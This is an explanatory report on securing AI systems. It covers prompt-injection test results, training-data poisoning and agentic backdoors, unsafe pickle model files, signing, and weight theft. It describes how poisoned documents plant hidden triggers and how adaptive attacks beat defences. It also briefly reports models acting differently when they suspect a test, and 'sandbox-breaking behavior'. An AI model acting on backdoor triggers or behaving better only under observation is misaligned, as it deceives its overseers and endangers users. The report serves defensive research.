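In randomised smoothing, the program makes many copies of the photo and adds random noise to each. It asks the classifier about every copy and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma). Let pA be the probability of the most common answer and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the returned answer stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 size smaller than

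R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normally distributed quantity has a 90 percent chance of falling below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its average, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. By symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

Suppose the colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels 90 percent of the noisy kettle photos "intact" and the other 10 percent "cracked". The radius is then 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. An attacker limited to that radius could change one pixel by about 163 on the scale from 0 to 255, or a thousand pixels by about 5 each.

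The proof works because the noise is much larger than the attacker's change. A small change to the photo shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The vote therefore can't change much, even if the classifier behaves as badly as possible where they don't overlap.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also hides details the model needs to classify the image. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of ImageNet photos at a radius of 0.5, with a model whose ordinary accuracy was 67 percent. At a radius of 3, they certified only 12 percent, and ordinary accuracy fell to 44 percent.

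Smoothing is also slow, because nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network and the program has to estimate it from many noisy copies. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the time needed as the method's main weakness. Because pA is estimated, the certificate holds with a high probability that the tester chooses, rather than with certainty.

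The certified guarantee applies only to changes inside the radius, which usually excludes a rotated photo or a sticker. The proof shows that the model's answer stays the same under those changes, but it doesn't show that the answer is correct. If the model misclassifies a shadow as a crack, the guarantee means it will make the same mistake on every version of the image inside the radius. The certificate also remains mathematically valid if someone poisoned the training data, although nobody should use such a model.

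### Image scores today

The table gives results under AutoAttack, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Test and model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, model without any defence | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' model | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, best entry | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet, best entry | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The two best entries on the leaderboard date from 2024, and Bunzel found nothing newer there. Better models may exist elsewhere. Wang (2024) reported in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* that training on a far larger set of images beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points, and Bunzel's figures don't seem to include that model.

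The best CIFAR-10 model comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They estimated how robustness grows with larger models and more data, and predicted that it would level off at about 90 percent. They then showed people the altered pictures that had fooled their model and estimated that human performance also levels off near 90 percent. The attack sometimes changes a small picture so much that the original label no longer fits. A standard set at 95 percent on this test would therefore require answers that people would call wrong.

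A model can also score well within the limit and still sort pictures differently from people, as *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) found for robust ImageNet classifiers.

### Counting attacks on language models

With text, no simple distance describes what the attacker may do. Adding the word "not" to an e-mail barely changes the text but reverses its meaning. A thief can also rewrite every sentence of the kettle e-mail and keep the same trick. The shop therefore can't name an ε that thieves will stay within, and without one there is no well-defined worst case to train against or certify.

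Testers report the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. The result depends on who wrote the attacks, how many times they could try and what the testers counted as a success.

AgentDojo, developed by researchers at ETH Zurich, is a widely used test for AI agents. It simulates four settings (an office, a travel service, the chat program Slack and a bank), each with tools the agent can use. A scenario combines a task from the user with a malicious task that an attacker hid in the material the agent reads. For the refund assistant, the user's task might be to answer a complaint and the attacker's task to pay a stranger. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

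According to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* page, the test also measures whether the agent still completes its legitimate tasks. Without this second measure, an assistant that refused to open any e-mail would score well, with an attack success rate of zero, despite being of no help to its users.

### 11 percent or 81 percent

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute (later the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a test of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model resisted AgentDojo's attacks better than most models at the time. The staff first ran the attacks that came with AgentDojo, and the strongest succeeded 11 percent of the time.

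They then worked with testers from the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this particular model. The team developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others it had held back, so that it couldn't tailor an attack to each task. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a thief might not need to know much about the shop's system.

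The model is long out of date, but the gap between the two figures still shows why testing only with known attacks is not enough, since a supplier could have truthfully advertised the 11 percent figure.

CAISI also added more serious malicious tasks, such as downloading and running a hostile program or sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and the agent often carried them out. In a set of five malicious tasks, attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time on average, but both the success rate and the harm varied widely between tasks. The average gives sending a harmless e-mail to a stranger the same weight as running a hostile program. A refund assistant that often sends thieves an apology and occasionally sends them money could therefore get the same score as one that often sends them money and occasionally sends an apology.

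### One e-mail or a hundred

The kettle thief can send many e-mails. If each e-mail succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 1 percent, that chance is about 50 percent after 69 e-mails and 63 percent after 100. If the developer cuts the success rate to 0.1 percent, the chance after 100 e-mails falls to about 10 percent, but it returns to 63 percent after 1,000 e-mails, which a script could send overnight.

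Real attempts are not quite independent. CAISI repeated each attack 25 times, which raised the average success rate on the five tasks from 57 to 80 percent. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 57 percent chance of success, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded on each task. The rate probably stayed lower because some tasks remained hard however often the team tried.

The security company Gray Swan found something similar with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after a hundred, but Gray Swan measured 33.6 percent and 63 percent. The shop should therefore treat the formula as a rough guide. It can overstate the risk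 from a thief who keeps sending much the same e-mail, and it may understate the risk from one who learns from each failure.

### Twelve defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get a model to break its developer's rules). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with the defence in mind, and got past most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time.

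AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time against MetaSecAlign, one of the defences, while an adaptive attack succeeded 96 percent of the time. The most resistant of four filters that screen text for hostile instructions let through 71 percent of attacks. The more than 500 participants in a competition beat every defence they attacked. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated attack succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded on all of them.

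Nasr and colleagues tested the defences under demanding conditions. The attacker had plenty of computing power and, in some tests, could see the suspicion score a filter gave each attempt. Few people would go to that trouble for a small gain. The conditions also differed between defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. The team accepts that filters are worth having because they stop careless attackers.

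Security engineers have good reason to assume a capable attacker, because one skilled person can write an attack and sell it to many unskilled ones. The study is unlikely to be a hostile critique of the industry, since Nasr works for OpenAI, Carlini for Anthropic, and several of their co-authors for Google DeepMind. They conclude only that a test can show that a defence is broken, not that it works.

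### The 2026 competition results

Since then, developers have put more effort into realistic tests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon worked with Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute on a public competition, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no hint of it.

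Every model failed at least once. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and successful attacks accumulated at a fairly steady rate as people made more attempts. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US center CAISI's account of the results, notes that more capable models were not always more robust. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 scored about the same on a hard science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

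A shop can't use these rates as an estimate of its own risk. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, which made the test harder for the model than most real attacks. But they also had to hide the attack, which made their task harder, and a thief who only wants a refund may not care what the assistant writes afterwards.

The overall rate also depends on whether it is calculated from all attempts or only from those submitted for judging. Participants could see the result of an attack before deciding whether to submit it, and they submitted only 67,634 of their attempts. Successes make up 3.2 percent of all attempts but 12.8 percent of submissions, and a supplier could call either figure the attack success rate.

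For Claude Opus 4.5, the competition and the Gray Swan test that The Decoder reported together give six different figures:

| What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts, out of all attempts in the competition | 0.5% |
| Successes when testers reran 2,679 attacks that had beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
| Success of a single strong attack | 4.7% |
| At least one success in ten attempts | 33.6% |
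| Competition scenarios in which anyone succeeded | 35.1% |
| At least one success in a hundred attempts | 63% |

All of these figures are correct. The figures for ten and a hundred attempts are probably the most useful for an assistant that reads e-mail from anyone. The first figure is the most likely to appear in an advertisement.

The reruns also showed that attacks carry over from strong models to weak ones much better than the reverse. The 44 attacks in the collection that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on every other model. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A shared test set of attacks on weak models would therefore make strong models look nearly invulnerable. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* shows how much the selection of attacks affects the measured success rate. In the earlier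 competition it covers, about 3 percent of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, yielding over 60,000 successful attacks, but a test set built from the results had a success rate near 100 percent on every agent tested.

### What developers report now

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. The results for prompt injection have improved a lot. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from summer 2026, gives results on a Gray Swan test with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 percent with 15. In the same comparison, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 20.0 percent of the time with 15 attempts.

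For agents that use a web browser, attackers succeeded 3.7 percent of the time against Opus 5 alone. With two safeguards added, one that scans incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions, attackers failed in all 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Sonnet 5, an older and cheaper Anthropic model, did better than Opus 5 without the safeguards, at 0.93 percent, so a buyer can't assume the flagship is safest for every job.

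This is real progress, and it matters to a shop choosing a model today. But the true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 2.3 percent, testers would see no successes in 129 independent scenarios about one time in twenty. The 1,130 attacks in the Gray Swan test also look like a fixed collection, probably gathered from attacks on earlier models. Attacks written for Opus 5 might succeed more often, given the jump from 11 to 81 percent in CAISI's test.

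OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic still treats it as an active problem because attackers adapt to known defences, according to The Space Lab.

A newer difficulty is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how careful it is in real use, a problem testers never had with image classifiers. Anthropic also relies on outside testers, monitoring during training and research into the model's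 internal workings.

### What a standard could ask for

ISO and IEC have a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. The first part, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess robustness. The second part, from 2023, sets out a method for using formal techniques, which prove that a network's output stays within stated bounds for a stated range of inputs. Neither part sets a minimum level of robustness that a network must reach.

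The series gives developers and auditors a common procedure for systems such as a small network that reads a pressure sensor, where an engineer can say what range of inputs to expect. It offers far less for the refund assistant. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that exact proofs had not scaled beyond moderate-sized networks. Nobody has a good mathematical description of "all e-mails that a thief might send" either, and faster computers don't solve that problem.

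For language models and agents, a standard could specify the test even if it can't specify the result. ETSI's provision 5.1.2-2, which requires systems to "withstand" attacks, would be much easier to audit with a report that covered the following:

- The attacker's budget. The report should give the testers' hours and computing costs, and what they knew about the defences. A budget of 40 skilled hours with full knowledge of the system prompt and filters would be tougher than most tests that suppliers now describe.
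- The number of attempts. Success rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts would let the shop pick the one that fits its situation. The testers should also give the raw counts and separate results for each kind of harm.
- The testers' independence. Somebody other than the developer should write at least some of the attacks, and nobody should train the model on them before the test. If the developer pays for the test, the report should disclose that.
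- An expiry date. The result might lapse after six months, or sooner if someone changes the model, the system prompt or the tools.
- The honest work. The same report should show how many ordinary customers the assistant served properly during the test.

Meeting these conditions costs money. A large developer can easily afford forty hours of expert time, but the same expense would be unreasonable for a shop with six employees. The developer or reseller should probably pay to test a typical refund assistant, leaving the shop with only the smaller check of its own system that ETSI already requires.

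A pass mark would also require a large test. To be 95 percent confident that attacks succeed less than 1 percent of the time, testers need about 300 independent attempts with no successes. For a limit of 0.1 percent, they need about 3,000. Even then, the result covers only attacks like the ones they tried, and the system may still be vulnerable to attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

The acceptable success rate for attacks also depends on the system around the model. Suppose each of a thief's e-mails has a 1 percent chance of success, the shop blocks a sender after three suspicious messages, and the assistant can refund at most 50 euros. The thief then has about a 3 percent chance of success per address, and the shop expects to lose about 1.50 euros for each address it blocks. The shop could accept that loss unless the thief has hundreds of addresses. With no limit on refunds or attempts,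 the same model could ruin the shop, but a regulator who set the pass mark at 1 percent would approve both setups.

So a single pass mark probably wouldn't work even for refund assistants alone, but buyers can still use a minimum score to reject products. If well-known attacks regularly succeed against an assistant that handles money, a buyer has enough reason to refuse it without a more sophisticated test. For products that meet the minimum, an operator can set its own limit for each kind of harm.

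## Protecting training data, models and bought-in components

Before anyone can test the refund assistant, its developer collects billions of words written by strangers, trains a model on them and stores the model in files that other companies download and adapt. An attacker can interfere at each step.

### Where the data came from

The simplest protection is to keep good records. For each public page in the training data, the developer can note the web address, the time of capture and a hash of the content. ETSI's standard calls for the address and the time. If someone tampered with a website for two days in March, the developer can use the capture times to check whether it copied the site on those days.

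Hashes help against an attacker who buys expired domains that appear in a published list of training data and replaces the files hosted there. If the list includes a hash of each original file, anyone who downloads a replacement can see that it doesn't match.

None of this helps if the page was malicious when the developer first copied it. Developers filter what they collect and give more weight to sources they trust, but anyone can edit some of those sources. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, which would make up about 0.27 percent of one well-known training set.

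Developers should also train models on machines that ordinary office accounts can't reach, so that an intruder who steals a salesperson's password can't alter the data or the training code. This protects data only after it is collected. An attacker can still poison the data beforehand, without breaking in, by posting text on a public website that developers later collect.

### How many documents an attacker needs

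Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data to poison a model. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to write more of it. Souly and colleagues, mostly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in October 2025.

The team trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They gave larger models proportionally more text, as is usual. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained each setup three times, which produced 72 models. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random words or pieces of words. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

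The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. That model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this didn't protect it. One possible reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the dilution.

The pattern also held for a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and for poisoning during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. In the fine-tuning tests, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

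This result is worrying because almost anyone could write 250 documents, but its scope is limited. Gibberish is a nuisance that users would notice, and Anthropic describes the planted behaviours as simple and low-stakes. The largest model tested was small compared with commercial ones. The team also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and more training on clean data did weaken the German backdoor.

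### From gibberish to hostile commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, and did include the later training. They trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's web address. The attacker could change that program at any time without altering the model again.

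Some of the poisoned documents imitated conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software fix. One of the triggers was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which staff at that company might type themselves. With this trigger, the largest agent ran the hostile command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of prompts when the poisoned documents were prose, compared with 3.2 percent when they were imitation conversations. The prose is also harder to spot, which is a problem for filtering.

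The attack worked on 13.1 percent of prompts for the smallest agent and 51.9 percent for the middle one, so size again gave no protection. But Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1 percent of the training text, which took about half a million documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish study. When they cut this to 2,500 documents and used a rare string of punctuation as the trigger, the attack worked on 1.4 percent of prompts in a single training run. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training text matters for this kind of backdoor, and neither study shows that 250 documents can hijack an agent.

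The evidence on whether later training on clean data removes a backdoor is mixed. Such training barely weakened the backdoor that Hu and colleagues had planted, but in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on people's preferred answers deactivated a backdoor from an earlier round of fine-tuning. The difference may lie in when or how the attacker plants the backdoor. Until researchers work that out, developers shouldn't rely on later training to remove backdoors.

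### Files that run when opened

A finished model is mostly a very long list of numbers, so loading one shouldn't require running a stranger's code. Yet many models come in pickle, a format from the programming language Python that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. The computer carries out these instructions as it loads the file.

An instruction can fetch and call almost any Python function. In a legitimate file, the function rebuilds a table of weights. An attacker can instead write an instruction that calls the function for running system commands and uses it to send the user's passwords elsewhere. This happens while the file is loading, before anyone queries the model.

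Safetensors and GGUF are safer formats because they hold only data in a fixed layout. The loading program reads the numbers into memory, and the file cannot make it call a function.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9 percent of popular model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, contained pickle files in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3 percent of 10,023 popular repositories, but counted only those created between July 2025 and June 2026. New projects seem to be moving away from pickle. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because people still download many older models, and publishers who convert a model to Safetensors often leave the pickle copy online.

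People who have to load a pickle file can use a restricted loader, which permits only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, a machine learning library, has used one by default since late 2024. But Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4 percent of the 1,426 pickle-only repositories they checked had a model that this loader would block. Some other libraries also turn the loader off.

Scanners look for suspicious instructions without running them. According to Qin and colleagues, the one Hugging Face uses raised false alarms on a quarter of the harmless files they tested, often enough that people will start to ignore its warnings. Their own scanner caught all 92 malicious files with a false alarm rate of 0.7 percent, but they had built the test collection themselves. It's simpler to refuse pickle files wherever a Safetensors copy exists.

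### Hashes and signatures

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed. But an attacker who can replace a model on a download page can probably replace the hash printed next to it too. A digital signature closes this gap. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains how it works for models:

1. The developer computes a hash for every file in the model, including the weights and the settings.
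2. It puts all the hashes in one list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key that nobody else has, and publishes the signature with the model.
4. The buyer decides whether to trust the signer, and checks the signature with the matching public key.
5. The buyer recomputes the hashes of the files on its own disk and compares them with the manifest. If a single one differs, it rejects the model.

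If an attacker changes a weight and updates the manifest to match, the manifest's signature is no longer valid, and creating a new valid one requires the private key.

A valid signature therefore proves who signed the files and that nobody has altered them since. Like a matching hash, it doesn't prove that the model behaves well. CoSAI accepts this, but goes too far in claiming that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". If the model turns out to be dangerous, the signature could support such a claim, because it is good evidence of who released the model.

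The developer should sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could swap the files before publication. The buyer should check the signature just before loading the model. If a private key leaks, a thief could sign malicious models in the developer's name. Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces this risk by using certificates that expire quickly.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has turned the method into a free tool, announced in April 2025 in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). Since March 2025, the chip company NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue. OpenSSF also describes a prototype for Google's Kaggle site that signs models automatically during upload. This is convenient for publishers, but a signature made at upload doesn't protect against earlier tampering.

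It's much harder to find out how many buyers check the signatures. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells customers to install a separate program and run the check themselves, which a busy engineer can easily skip.

### Lists of ingredients

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, so that a company can quickly check whether it uses one with a newly discovered flaw. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which agencies from several other countries co-signed in July, sets out what the list should contain for any software. Lists for AI systems may need extra entries.

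The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) agreed on those extra entries in May, all of them voluntary. They fall into seven groups: the list itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. For each model, the list should give its producer, version and known limitations, the model it descends from, and a hash that ties the entry to particular files.

A shop with an AI bill of materials could check whether its assistant's model was trained on a dataset later found to be poisoned. At present, the list usually wouldn't name any datasets. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used an OWASP tool to generate lists for 97,940 models from their public pages. The average list scored 54 out of 100 for completeness. Only 39 percent named a dataset, and just 211 models had a meaningful description.

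The score partly reflects the tool. Some fields were empty for every model, which suggests that the tool had nowhere to find the information. The study also doesn't show how many publishers write their own lists. But a tool can't recover facts that a publisher never wrote down, and a victim of data poisoning most needs to know where the data came from.

### Checking a model that someone else trained

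Suppose a reseller downloads an open model and adapts it for the shop. It can choose a safe format, check the signature, read the list of components and rerun the developer's tests. These steps could all succeed without revealing a backdoor in the model.

Backdoors survive testing because the tester doesn't know the trigger. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes an experiment in which models behaved helpfully until the system prompt mentioned a particular year. No ordinary set of test questions would cover every year, name, file path and phrase that an attacker might pick. Standard tests of general ability don't reveal backdoors either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5 percent on these tests, while the clean one averaged 58.3 percent.

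Testers who only read an agent's answers may miss a backdoor even when the trigger comes up. *SilentCall* (2026) covers agents that give the same reply with or without the trigger but secretly use a tool differently. A backdoored refund assistant could write a polite apology and also send the customer list to a stranger. Testers need to inspect the assistant's tool use as well as its replies.

Some newer methods search for the trigger directly. A Microsoft scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Those results are for backdoors with a fixed output, and the scanner did less well when the planted behaviour varied. Thirteen clean models is also a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a one in eighteen chance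 of flagging none of them.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that looks for traces of the trigger in a model's weights without running the model. It found part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. In eight other models, trained with a penalty apparently meant to hide the trigger, traces remained but no longer ranked highest. An attacker who knows about a scanner can evidently train a model to make the trigger harder to detect.

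These tools are worth running on any model from an unfamiliar source. A clean scan is useful evidence, but it's far weaker than the evidence a valid signature gives that a model hasn't been tampered with.

### Guarding the weights

A developer that sells access to a model over the internet has to keep the weights secret, because a thief who copies them gets an expensive product for free and can remove its safeguards. The usual protections are to keep few copies, encrypt them, limit which staff and programs can read them, and log every access. These measures hinder researchers who work with the weights every day, so companies are tempted to loosen them.

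Developers limit the number of queries per account and look for suspicious patterns to hinder thieves who copy a model through its answers. The limit can't be very low, because an honest business may send thousands of queries a day. A patient thief can also get around it by opening many accounts. These limits therefore make copying slower and more expensive, but not impossible.

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Level 1 should keep out amateurs, level 3 should keep out criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, and level 5 should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

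METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found commitments on weight security in 11 companies' policies, but companies rarely say which RAND level they meet. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had put its own "ASL-3" standard in place, which is meant to stop most attackers but not state programmes that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's policy recommends security at about RAND levels 2 to 4, depending on what a model can do, but this recommendation doesn't confirm that the company meets those levels.

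Outsiders have to estimate which security level the leading laboratories have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker put most of them between levels 2 and 3, with perhaps some work on level 4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly level 3. Both are informed guesses, and if either is right, a determined state could probably steal the weights.

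*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what level 5 would take. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because a company that wants these by 2028 or 2029 has to start now. One of its ideas is to physically limit how fast data can leave the site that holds the weights. At one megabit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about three months to steal, which gives security staff some time to detect the theft.

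### The break-in at Anthropic

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral, which had taken part in a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws, told Anthropic that it had got into the company's internal systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's researchers tried for a few days without success, then used AI agents, which found a way in within 12 hours.

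The agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages. According to Inc. Russia, which summarises a Washington Post report, some of those messages discussed the company's most advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said the agents had accessed a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, with contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said they hadn't reached source code, weights or customers' conversations, and that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum,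 in line with normal industry practice.

Both companies have a commercial interest in their version of events. Cathedral sells security services to the US government, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, but he saw this as a problem for the whole industry.

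If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its office systems and its weights worked. But knowledge of how to build a model is also worth stealing, and a later RAND report points out that it is much harder to secure than weights because it is spread across documents, messages and people's heads. Slack messages about unreleased models are a good example. Neither signed models nor cleaner training data would have made a difference here.

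Attackers can also gain access through contractors. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes an April 2026 incident in which unauthorised people used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. This access let them use the model without stealing it.

### Retiring a model

When a developer withdraws a model, it should delete the copies it controls and cancel the passwords and keys that went with them. It can't recall copies that other people have downloaded, and the signature on those copies stays valid because it only records who signed the files. So the developer has to tell its customers to stop using the model. Customers with a good list of components can find where they are still running it.

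### What still gets through

With all these protections, the shop can be fairly sure that nobody swapped the model on its way from the developer and that loading it won't run an attacker's code. But someone could have poisoned the data before the developer collected it, and a model with a backdoor hidden this way would still have a safe format, a valid signature and good test scores.

Hu and colleagues conclude that, since nobody can guarantee clean data, the more practical defence is to check an agent's actions before they take effect. For example, a backdoored refund assistant must still send a request to the payment system, and that request can be checked whatever triggered the backdoor.

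## Limiting what a manipulated language model can do

A program that checks payment requests works the same way whether a backdoor, a hidden instruction or an honest mistake produced them. The UK's NCSC wants designers to rely on this kind of check against prompt injection too. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, argues that developers may never fully fix the flaw inside the model and should limit the damage it can do.

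### A deputy that strangers can confuse

Separating commands from input stops SQL injection because a database engine treats the two differently. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text before it. As David C points out, developers who label untrusted text, or train the model to give it less weight, are therefore imposing a distinction on a technology that doesn't have one.

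He prefers to compare prompt injection to an older problem, the confused deputy. The deputy is a program with more privileges than its user. In the textbook case, a compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to the folder that held the billing records, but its users did not. One user told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. Programmers can fix this kind of program by making it check each request against the user's own permissions.

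The refund assistant is also a deputy, because the shop lets it issue refunds, which customers can't do themselves. To check a request against the requester's rights, it would have to reliably distinguish the shop's text from the customer's, which a language model doesn't do. David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Designers should assume that anyone whose text reaches the model can use every tool connected to it.

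He passes on a rule from an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While reading a customer's e-mail, the shop's assistant could then do only what that customer can do on the shop's website, such as look up their own orders or ask for a return. Some risk remains, and if the shop can't accept it, a language model may be the wrong tool.

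David C worries that companies will repeat the history of SQL injection. People first described that attack in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults have since made the attack rare, but they came only after a decade of leaks.

### When training and filtering are enough

There is a reasonable case for being less strict. Banks accept some card fraud because preventing all of it would cost more, and a shop could treat prompt injection the same way. Developers have also made attacks much less likely to succeed, as the test results for Claude Opus 5 showed. A filter in front of the model forces an attacker to write text that fools both the filter and the model.

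David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder, and cites Microsoft's work on marking outside text as separate from instructions. He is much less keen on lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers can reword any phrase. He also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

The comparison with card fraud is imperfect because a bank knows roughly what fraud will cost it next year, while a test's success rate covers only the attacks that the testers tried. Adaptive attackers have beaten most published defences. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their filters depend on current language models.

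Which side is right depends mostly on the worst harm a successful attack can do. Training and filtering are probably enough for an assistant that summarises newsletters for one reader, where a successful attack produces a misleading summary. An assistant that can pay any sum into any account needs more protection, because a single successful attack could cost more than the assistant saves in a year. Filters are still worth having there because they reduce how often the other protections are needed.

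### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, from ETH Zurich, IBM, Google and several other organisations, looked for narrower agents that people can build safely now, rather than agents that can do anything. Their six design patterns share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

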